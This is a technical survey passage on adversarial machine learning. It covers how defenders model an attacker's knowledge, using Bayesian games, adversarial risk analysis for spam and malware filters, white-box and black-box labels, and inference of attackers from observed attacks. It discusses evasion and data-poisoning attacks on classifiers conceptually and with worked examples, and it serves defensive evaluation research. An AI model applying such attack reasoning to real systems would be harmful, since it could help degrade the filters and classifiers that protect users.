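In at least one problem, no amount of extra data compensates for the attacker seeing the sample. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a family of distributions that a learner can identify from a finite sample if an oblivious attacker adds data, but not if an aware attacker does. Subsampling cannot help here because the dataset that Blanc and Valiant require grows with the number of values the data can take, which is infinite in this problem. Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as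 somewhat contrived, so it is better evidence of the limits of the equivalence theorem than of the risk to any real system.

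## The defender's own uncertainty about the attacker

A defender who keeps training data secret seldom knows how much attackers have learned about it. An attacker may have a stolen copy, a rough idea of the source, or a mistaken guess. The distribution μ describes what one such attacker believes about the system. To estimate the likely damage, defenders need a second distribution, over the attackers they might face.

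### Two layers of belief

Write ν for the defender's distribution. Each attacker it covers has their own μ, gain function g and capability set Ω, which together determine the attack A* that they choose. If d(A*; θ0) is the damage this attack does to the real system, the defender's expected damage is:

E_{(μ, g, Ω)∼ν}[d(A*(μ, g, Ω); θ0)]

Each attacker chooses using their own μ, and the defender then averages the results using ν.

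An evaluator who merges the two distributions can predict the wrong attack. Suppose the malware analysts use system 1 of the two-system example, and they think the attacker is equally likely to be an insider who knows they use system 1 or an outsider who is sure they use system 2. The insider chooses attack a and gains 10, while the outsider chooses attack b and gains nothing, so the average damage is 5. Averaging the two attackers' beliefs first produces a single attacker at p = 0.5, who chooses attack c and gains 6, although neither the insider nor the outsider would choose c. The defender's distribution over beliefs is a hyper-distribution, and its average is not enough here because each attacker already holds one particular belief.

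The formula uses d instead of g because an attacker's gain may not match the defender's loss. In Nelson and colleagues' spam attack, for example, an attacker who knows nothing about the target email may do more damage than one who knows it exactly, because sending a whole dictionary can make the filter block a lot of other mail. The upper bound from perfect knowledge therefore applies to the defender's loss only if that loss rises and falls with the attacker's gain.

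Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, model both layers for an intruder moving through a computer network. The defender places a few detectors, and the intruder picks a route to a critical machine. Kouam and Rass consider an intruder who sees where the detectors are, one who thinks every placement is equally likely, and one with a private belief about how likely each machine is to be guarded. The defender does not know this private belief and models it with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. Kouam and Rass suggest that the defender could also shape the belief by planting misleading traces, and report that this recovers some of what the defender loses when the intruder can see the detectors. However, their model assumes that the defender knows the distribution of beliefs the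 deception will produce.

### Bayesian games

In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to analyse games whose players don't know each other's aims. Each player has a type, known only to them, that determines their payoffs, and the other players assign probabilities to the possible types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of any player can do better on average by changing strategy while the other players keep theirs.

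Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this idea to a learner who fits a regression model and an adversary who alters the data that the model will be used on. The learner does not fully know the adversary's objective and has a prior over it. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, set out the game in detail. In the simplest version, the adversary's cost is:

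Σ cᵢ (x̄ᵢ·w − zᵢ)² + ‖X − X̄‖²

Here w is the model's weights, x̄ᵢ is item i after alteration, and zᵢ is the prediction the adversary wants for it. The last term is the penalty for changing the data from X to X̄. The weights cᵢ measure how much the adversary cares about each item, and only the adversary knows them. The learner chooses the w with the lowest expected loss under the prior, and the adversary chooses the alteration that minimises their own loss given the actual cᵢ. If the prior puts all its probability on one set of cᵢ, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

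For example, suppose an insurer predicts drivers' claims by multiplying their reported mileage by w, and that every driver's true mileage and true claims are both 4. Half the drivers don't care about the prediction (c = 0) and report 4. The other half want a prediction of zero (c = 3), and their best report is 4/(1 + 3w²). At w = 1 they report 1. The insurer would respond by raising w, which would make these drivers under-report even more. At equilibrium, w is about 1.15 and the second group reports 0.8. The insurer now overestimates the honest drivers' claims at 4.6, because it cannot tell the groups apart.

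Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which a game like this has exactly one equilibrium, and Guo and colleagues extended those conditions to other measures of error. With several equilibria, the learner might prepare for one while the adversary played another.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, let the defender use any classifier at all. An attacker of type i who sends item v gains Uᵢᵘ(v) if it gets through and loses Uᵢᵈ(v) if the defender catches it. If the defender catches it with probability π(v), the attacker's average gain is:

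Uᵢᵘ(v) − π(v)[Uᵢᵘ(v) + Uᵢᵈ(v)]

To hold each type i to an average gain of at most Gᵢ with as few false alarms as possible, the defender should set:

π(v) = max{0, maxᵢ [Uᵢᵘ(v) − Gᵢ] / [Uᵢᵘ(v) + Uᵢᵈ(v)]}

So the defender needs to choose only one number, Gᵢ, for each type of attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the best choice of these numbers gives the defender's equilibrium strategy.

They illustrate the result with 284,807 card payments and a fraudster who gains the amount of the payment, A, if it goes through and loses nothing otherwise. The formula then reduces to 1 − G/A for payments above G. With G at €70, the bank flags half of €140 payments and 90% of €700 payments, so the fraudster averages €70 either way. The best rule flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time when blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6% of its value, but only about 10% of the time when it cost 7.4%.

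This illustration has only one type of attacker, so it does not show how uncertainty changes the defence. Suppose there might also be a fraudster who gains a flat €100 from any successful payment. To keep this fraudster's expected gain to €95 or less, the bank would have to flag at least 5% of payments of every size, including small ones that it could otherwise leave unflagged.

In both games, the defender has a prior over the attacker's goals but not over the attacker's beliefs. At equilibrium, the attacker correctly anticipates the defender's strategy, so neither game uses μ. Roussillon and Loiseau's basic game also assumes that the attacker's type is the only thing not known to both players. They show that a defender who trains on labelled data does not need to know how often attacks and each attacker type occur, but still needs to know each type's payoffs.

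Researchers continue to use such models. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) gives the defender of an electricity system a distribution over attacker profiles. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) has the defender update the probabilities of attacker types as it observes events.

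### Adversarial risk analysis step by step

Adversarial risk analysis, which Ríos Insua and others introduced in 2009, advises one side only. The defender doesn't look for an equilibrium, but forecasts the attacker's action and then chooses the best response to the forecast. *Adversarial classification* applies the method to a spam filter whose attackers can add innocent words to their messages. The defender goes through these steps:

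1. Use untampered mail to estimate the proportion of spam, and how often each combination of words occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.
2. Write down the attacker's decision. For each possible alteration, the attacker's expected utility depends on the value of getting through, the cost of the alteration, and the attacker's own estimate of the probability that the filter will block the result.
3. Put a probability distribution on each of these quantities, since the defender knows none of them exactly.
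4. Draw one value from each distribution, find the alteration that would be best for that simulated attacker, and record it. Repeat this many times.
5. Take the share of simulated attackers who turn message x into message x′ as the probability of that alteration, P(x → x′).
6. When a message x′ arrives, add up all the ways in which it could have started as spam, and choose the label with the highest expected utility.

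The attacker's estimate in step 2 comes from the attacker's beliefs, μ, and the distributions in step 3 are part of the defender's beliefs, ν.

The last step uses two weights. One is for spam (+) and the other for legitimate mail (−), which the attacker leaves alone:

S = p(+) Σₓ P(x → x′) p(x | +)

L = p(−) p(x′ | −)

The filter then chooses the label c that maximises u(c, +)S + u(c, −)L, where u is the defender's utility for giving label c to a message of each kind.

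Suppose 40% of mail is spam, and the filter looks for only two words, "offer" and "meeting". The combination of both words occurs in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, so an ordinary filter compares 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 with 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and delivers the message. But "offer" alone occurs in 20% of spam, and 70% of simulated attackers add "meeting" to it. Of those whose spam already contains both words, 20% leave it alone. The weight for spam is now:

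0.4 × (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.057

This is higher than 0.03 and makes the probability of spam about 65%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the filter should block the message. If a correct label scores 1, delivering spam scores −1, and blocking legitimate mail scores −5, the filter should deliver the message, because blocking is then better only when the probability of spam is above 75%.

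The method can also make a filter more lenient. Suppose "offer" alone occurs in 2% of legitimate mail, and only 5% of simulated attackers would send such spam unchanged. An ordinary filter would block the message, but the new filter delivers it because the new weights are 0.004 for spam and 0.012 for legitimate mail. The reasoning is that a real spammer would have disguised the message, so a spammer who never disguises anything would get through. If the defender thinks that more than about 11% of spammers never disguise their messages, the filter should block the message.

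### Tests on spam and malware

*Adversarial classification* tested the method on 4,601 emails, each represented by the presence or absence of 54 words. The attacker could add one word to each spam message and knew the true value of the probability in step 2. The defender simulated 1,000 attackers for each possible original message. The baseline was naive Bayes, a standard filter that treats words as independent. Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* that it was 88.6% accurate on unaltered mail.

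| Filter, tested on attacked mail | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 76.1% | 50.0% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

(The published table gives 68% instead of 6.8%, but this must be a misprint, because it is incompatible with 76.1% accuracy.)

The new filter was more accurate under attack than naive Bayes was without an attack. Much of the improvement came from blocking legitimate mail less often, because the simulated attackers hardly ever left spam unchanged, as in the "offer" example. The real attacker in the test behaved the same way, and its gains and costs were exactly the averages of the defender's distributions. The result therefore shows how well the method works when the defender is roughly right about the attacker.

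*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to other kinds of classifier. Its procedure draws a possible original file, simulates what an attacker would do to it, and keeps the original if the result resembles the file that arrived. The classifier then averages its predictions over the kept originals.

The experimenters tested the new method on a classifier that sorts files into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs using 76 yes-or-no features. An attacker who could change one feature lowered the classifier's accuracy from 68% to 52%, and the new method raised it to 66%. A simpler defence, which assumed the original was equally likely to be any file one change away from the observed one, left accuracy at 52%. This suggests that the benefit came from modelling what the attacker would want to do, not just from allowing for tampering.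 But here too, the experimenters centred the defender's distributions on the attacker's real values.

For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues modify adversarial training, which they point out usually puts all the probability on a single attack, calculated with full knowledge of the network. They instead use one distribution over the attacker's method and another over the network's weights, which the attacker may not know. On handwritten digits, the resulting network resisted two standard attacks better than a network given ordinary adversarial training. The new version also had other changes, so the test does not isolate the effect of either distribution.

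### The dispute over common knowledge

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When Dalvi and others first treated spam filtering as a game in 2004, they assumed that each side knew all the other's parameters, which they acknowledged was a very strong assumption. Supporters of adversarial risk analysis object to assuming such common knowledge because attackers hide their aims and resources, and because the assumption makes a defence fragile. If the defender knew the attacker's utilities and beliefs exactly, every P(x → x′) would be 0 or 1, and a small error in those utilities could make the filter prepare for the wrong alteration.

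Bayesian games allow the defender to be uncertain about the attacker's type, but Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that this only shifts the common-knowledge assumption from the players' types to the prior over those types. The players are still supposed to share that prior and to know that they share it. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) relaxes the assumption further by letting players learn the type distribution through repeated games, although the family of distributions it belongs to is still common knowledge.

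Bayesian games and adversarial risk analysis often recommend the same defence. Banks and colleagues prove that they agree when the attacker sees the defence before acting. In a Bayesian game, the defender averages over attacker types, each of which has a best attack. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender averages over attacks, weighting each by the total probability of the types that would choose it, which gives the same sum with the terms grouped differently. The dispute in this case is about where the prior comes from and who has to share it. When the two sides act at the same time, the recommended defences can differ.

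Banks and colleagues note that game theorists including Harsanyi and Roger Myerson have criticised the broader idea of assigning subjective probabilities to an opponent's actions. One difficulty is that the probabilities can be arbitrary. For example, the spam filter's designers chose bell-like and skewed curves partly because they were easy to adjust, and another expert could choose different ones.

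The usual reply is to vary the assumptions and see whether the decision changes. In the example with both words, if the two kinds of error are equally bad, the filter blocks the message as long as more than about 37% of attackers would add "meeting". Experts who put the figure at 50% and 90% would therefore both block it. *Adversarial classification* reports a larger test, in which the attacker's estimates of being blocked differed from those the defender expected. The filter's accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. A rival filter that treated the attacker's estimates as known did about as well when its assumed values were nearly right, but worse when they were far off. Assuming too much uncertainty lowered accuracy against an attacker who behaved as expected. These tests varied only one of the defender's assumptions and did not include an attacker with a different goal or one who could add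 more words than the defender allowed for.

A second difficulty is that the chain of beliefs about beliefs can continue indefinitely. To forecast the attacker's actions, the defender has to estimate how likely the attacker thinks a message is to be blocked. That depends on how the attacker thinks the filter works, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects attackers to do. Banks and colleagues count three distributions that a defender needs in order to model an attacker's decision directly: one for the attacker's utilities, one for the attacker's probabilities for the outcomes, and one for the attacker's forecast of the defence. If the defender derives that forecast from the attacker's view of the defender's problem, the number rises to five, and each further level adds more.

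Banks and colleagues recommend stopping when the defender has no more information and using a non-informative prior, such as equal probabilities, at that level. They cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. The spam filter stops after one level. It models the attacker's estimate as close to the filter's own probability that the message is spam, with an adjustable error.

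Stopping like this is practical, but a non-informative prior is still an assumption, since it depends on the choice of scale. The experiments also involved people playing games, so they may be a poor guide to attackers who use software to search for weaknesses. A defender can check whether the stopping point matters by adding one more level and seeing whether the decisions change.

The regress is less of a problem when attackers can study the system before they act. Ríos Insua and colleagues consider perfect knowledge unrealistic in most cases, but accept that it can be a useful assumption when the defender moves first and the attacker has time to observe the result. An attacker who has worked out how the filter responds to each message does not need to guess what its designers believe, so the defender does not need to model those guesses. The defender still has to estimate what attackers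 want and what they lose by making each alteration.

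## How evaluations choose and report what the attacker knows

Few evaluators write down a distribution over attackers, or even one attacker's distribution μ. Most choose a label, such as "white-box" or "limited knowledge", and describe the attacker in a sentence or two. Translating these labels into distributions over the knowledge space Θ shows how much they leave unspecified.

### Box labels as distributions

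The white-box setting is the easiest to express as a probability distribution. NIST requires a white-box attacker to have full knowledge of the system, including any defences, so μ is a Dirac measure on the true system θ0, provided that θ0 includes the defences. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) calls the white-box setting the established threat model for adversarial robustness.

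NIST's black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system. This description doesn't specify which systems belong in Θ or how likely each one is, so many distributions fit it. If the attacker can submit queries, the distribution μ will change during the attack.

One of NIST's grey-box examples is an attacker who knows the architecture but not the trained parameters, so μ spreads over the weights that training could have produced. Another attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, so μ spreads over the datasets that could have led to that model. Not knowing the data doesn't hinder this attacker in evading the model, because their gain then depends only on the model, but it may matter a lot if they want to poison the next round of training.

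Researchers also disagree about what the labels mean. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) test a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. Their black-box attacker can follow the classifier's gradients, which NIST's could not, and knows everything except that the defence exists. This attacker is certain that the classifier is undefended, so μ has zero entropy and assigns the true system zero probability.

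Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, divide an attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training and the defence. Their example is projected gradient descent, a standard evasion attack that follows the gradient while keeping the change to the input within a limit. Its designers described one of their tests as black-box because they built the attack on an independently trained copy of the target. By Fenaux and Kerschbaum's account, that attacker knew the target's architecture, training data, training procedure and defence, and lacked only the trained weights, so μ is the distribution of networks that repeated training would produce.

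The meaning of "limited knowledge" also varies between papers. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, use it for an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the model and its objective, but not the defence. In Xiao and colleagues' work on feature selection, the limited-knowledge attacker lacked the training data instead.

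Carnerero-Cano and colleagues model an attacker who designs poison for an undefended model, but whose gain function g penalises poison that looks suspicious. The attacker's uncertainty about defences therefore appears in g and not in μ. The researchers chose this approach because existing defences rest on different assumptions, and they wanted one attack that would work against many of them. They acknowledge that an attack tailored to a particular defence might do more damage.

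Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defences makes their main claim, that existing defences fail, harder to show. Their attack got past defences it was not designed for, and an attacker who knew those defences could do at least as well. The same assumption would make it too easy to show that a defence, including their own BayesClean, works.

| Label | What the attacker lacks | Attacker's distribution μ |
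|---|---|---|
| White-box (NIST) | Nothing | All probability on the true system |
| Black-box (NIST) | Nearly everything | Unspecified, and may change with queries |
| Black-box (Räber and colleagues) | Knowledge that a defence exists | All probability on the undefended classifier |
| Black-box (projected gradient descent, as described by Fenaux and Kerschbaum) | The trained weights | Spread over the networks that the same training could produce |
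| Limited knowledge (Carnerero-Cano and colleagues) | The defence | All probability on an undefended model |
| Limited knowledge (Xiao and colleagues) | The training data | All probability on a system trained on surrogate data |

Vague labels make it hard to compare attacks. *SoK*, a separate survey (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the answers are, how much data the attacker has, and how closely those data resemble the target's. Half of the 24 resulting combinations had no published attack. These include every combination in which the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, although Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic situation.

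They also found that some researchers had compared a new attack with older ones that assumed less knowledge. In one case, they gave the older attack surrogate models as well, and this overturned the claim that the new attack was better.

Even a fair comparison of published attacks may be a poor measure of how much knowledge helps an attacker. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared three transfer attacks on ImageNet whose attackers all had the training data, the training procedure and a list of possible architectures. Average success ranged from 72.4% to 93.48%. Another attack used only the labels the target returned and succeeded 99.49% of the time, compared with 97.1% for one that used the target's parameters. The attacks differed in their search methods and in their limits on changes to the inputs, which probably explains much of the variation.

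### What outsiders can access in practice

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Of these, 201 answered every question. The questions included what a third party (anyone outside the company and its clients) could access.

| What a third party can access | Share of participants |
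|---|---|
| Queries and the model's outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the model itself | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

White-box evasion requires access to the model and the ability to submit inputs. It would have been possible for 4.1% of participants' systems, and black-box evasion for 34.6%. In 71.6% of cases, outsiders had no access to the training data.

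Systems that allowed queries tended to allow very few or very many. About 16% of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, but the attacks in eight of the 22 black-box evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed a number in that range.

For most of these systems, a realistic μ for an outsider would spread its probability over multiple datasets and sets of weights, but the outsider would still know a fair amount. Almost 89% of participants used open-source code, and 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models. Someone attacking one of these fine-tuned models might narrow the original model down to a few public candidates while knowing very little about the private data. A hundred yes-or-no answers to queries can remove at most 100 bits of entropy on average, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty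 about a large network's weights but may be enough to identify the original model.

About 17% of participants who kept their training data inaccessible had taken more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could read it or perhaps tamper with it.

The survey has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and its sample over-represents Europe. Participants could report only the kinds of access they knew about, so Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. The 4.1% figure is also a poor estimate of the chance that the next attacker will know the model, because it describes systems rather than attackers. Attackers may look for systems that are easy to access, and some are employees.

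### Inferring knowledge from observed attacks

A defender who has seen attacks could try to infer the attacker's μ from them. In the two-system example, an attacker who maximises expected gain chooses attack c when p is between 0.25 and 0.6. A defender who sees attack c and knows the attacker's gains can rule out values of p outside this range, but cannot narrow it further. A cautious attacker, however, would choose c whatever the value of p.

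Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, study this inverse problem for attackers who alter the inputs to a trained model. They describe an attacker by three components (K, C, O). K is the attacker's knowledge, meaning the model they think the defender uses. C is their capability, and O is their objective. If the defender's model is linear, with outputs Mx for an input x, the attacker chooses the change α that solves:

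maximise ‖M′α‖²_W, with ‖α‖_C ≤ c

M′ is the attacker's version of M, W represents how much the attacker cares about moving each output, and C and c limit the size of the change.

Choi and colleagues prove that different attackers can make the same attack on a linear learner. For any attack and any two of the three components, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal. For example, suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of two features, and two attackers want to raise it. One thinks the weights are 3 and 4, and can change both features equally easily. Their best change of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). The other thinks both weights are 1 but finds the second feature easier to change, with the limit 4α₁² + 3α₂² ≤ 3.36, where α₁ and α₂ are the changes to the two features. Their best change is also (0.6, 0.8).

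The theorem is somewhat weaker than it sounds. The proof for the objective requires M′ to be invertible, so the model must have as many outputs as inputs. The proof for capability uses a limit under which many attacks are equally good, so the observed attack is only one of several the attacker might have made.

Uncertainty can also leave no trace in the attacks. Suppose a third attacker thinks the weights are equally likely to be (6, 0) or (0, 8). If their gain is the rise in the score, the expected gain of a change α is:

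½(6α₁) + ½(8α₂) = 3α₁ + 4α₂

This attacker has 1 bit of entropy but behaves exactly like one who is certain that the weights are (3, 4) and so has zero entropy. No number of attacks on this model would distinguish the two. SHERLOC could not report the difference anyway, because its K is a single model rather than a distribution.

SHERLOC searches for an attacker whose best attacks are as close as possible to the observed ones. The defender must know the general form of the attacker's problem and the original version of every altered input, which a real defender often would not have. Choi and colleagues score each recovered component so that 1 means a perfect match with the truth and 0 means no improvement on the starting guess.

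The inferred attackers reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly in most tests, but SHERLOC recovered knowledge poorly. On artificial data with linear models, knowledge scored between 0.02 and 0.40. Choi and colleagues also tried models with squared terms, which respond differently to a change depending on the input, so each attack provides new information. Capability and objective then scored close to 1 on artificial data, but knowledge scored only about 0.5 with 12 features, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely helped.

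The inferred attackers were still useful for defence. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist them and compared the improvement with that from knowing the real attacker. The defence achieved 89% to 100% of the improvement from knowing the real attacker when SHERLOC had to infer the attacker's knowledge, and 72% to 105% when it had to infer the attacker's objective. In one test on handwritten digits, the recovery score for knowledge was close to zero, but the defence achieved 95% to 97% of that improvement. This makes sense because the defence depends only on how the attacker behaves, and attackers who are impossible to tell apart behave in the same way.

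However, even knowing the real attacker exactly would have raised the probability the model gave to the correct label by only 0.065 in the test on digits, and by 0.04 and 0.03 in two other tests. Choi and colleagues left out tests in which this knowledge made no measurable difference. The results are good evidence that a defender can prepare for more attacks of the same kind, but they do not show that the defender could predict what the attacker would do after the system changed, when attackers who used to behave alike might start to behave differently.

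Choi and colleagues also tried starting from a prior over the attacker's knowledge, assuming that the attacker had trained a surrogate on data from the same source as the defender's. For linear models, this assumption gives an approximately Gaussian distribution of surrogates, which the defender can estimate from their own model and data. Each attacker in this distribution is certain of one model, so the distribution is a form of the defender's ν, not of μ. An evaluator could use it to simulate attackers before seeing any attacks.

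### Testing the worst case or a range

Some evaluators test only against fully informed attackers, because if no such attacker can do serious damage, no less informed attacker with the same capability can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also appeals to Kerckhoffs' principle, so that an evaluation measures the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of the attacker.

Worst-case testing also gives evaluators less freedom to choose assumptions that favour their own systems. It requires the Dirac measure on θ0, while countless other distributions would make a weak system look safe. Even Grosse and colleagues, who want researchers to study more realistic attackers, advise against security assessments that depend on settings the owner can easily change, such as query limits.

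The main objection to assuming a fully informed attacker is that such attackers seem to be rare. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not find a real attacker who computed gradients. This is only weak evidence about the future, since attackers have little reason to compute gradients while simpler methods still work.

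A worst-case result can also hide differences that matter to a defender. Suppose a fully informed attacker can do 10 units of damage against either of two defences, while an outsider can do 9 against the first and 2 against the second. A worst-case test would rate the defences equally, but if 5% of attackers are fully informed and the rest are outsiders, the expected damage is 9.05 with the first and 2.4 with the second. The second defence would lose this advantage if the details of the system leaked to everyone.

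Much of the disagreement goes away once evaluators consider what they are trying to prove. A sensible rule is to choose the assumption that makes the claim hardest to support, which means giving the attacker little knowledge when claiming that an attack works and a lot when claiming that a defence works. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys methods that people use to protect their own images, for example by altering a photograph so that face-recognition software fails on it. The person altering the photograph plays the attacker's role and can rarely inspect the software that will process it, so black-box is the demanding test.

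Athalye and colleagues think a compelling threat model for testing a defence should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. A claim that a system is secure still requires a test against a fully informed attacker. Tests against less informed attackers help estimate the likely damage and how much harm a leak would cause.

### A way to report the attacker's knowledge

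None of these works gives a complete scheme for reporting knowledge as a distribution. The scheme below is inferred from the 2013 formula and the problems the surveys found.

An evaluation would first list what the attacker knows about each component: the data, the features, the algorithm, the parameters, the defence, and any random draws. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, also calls for listing the model version, the query budget, and what the attacker can observe. This list lets readers see when one attacker knows everything another does and more. Often neither does, for example when one has the data and the other the architecture.

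The evaluator would then describe the distribution over whatever the attacker does not know. A procedure for generating candidate systems is usually enough. In the malware example, the evaluator might draw 475 samples from public repositories, pick one of four clustering methods at random, and use the default settings. The evaluator should also report how many candidates the attacker considers, even if the attacker relies on a single surrogate, and whether the true system could be among them. Reporting the entropy of μ is optional, because it can include a lot of uncertainty that does not affect the attack.

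Finally, the evaluation would measure the gap to perfect knowledge. The evaluator finds the best attack under μ, tries it on the true system, and subtracts its gain from the highest gain found with full knowledge. Both searches should use the same Ω and similar effort. The fully informed attacker's candidates should include every attack from the other tests, so that the gap is never negative. Biggio and colleagues suggested such a comparison in their 2013 clustering paper but did not carry it out.

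In the two-system example, if the analysts really use system 1, the results would be:

| Attacker's probability for system 1 | Entropy (bits) | Attack chosen | Expected gain | Actual gain | Gap to perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | a | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | c | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | b | 6.4 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker at 0.7 is more uncertain than the one at 0.2 but does as much damage as a fully informed attacker. If the gap in damage between the uncertain attacker and the fully informed one is small for every plausible μ, keeping the system's details secret provides little protection. If the gap is large, the owner is relying on the attacker's ignorance and should plan for a leak. When μ involves random surrogates, the evaluator should repeat the test with several sets of them and report how much the gap varies.

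For Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' study, the report would state that the attacker knows the data, the features, the model and its objective, and assigns probability 1 to there being no defence. The report would leave the gap blank because they chose not to build attacks tailored to each defence.
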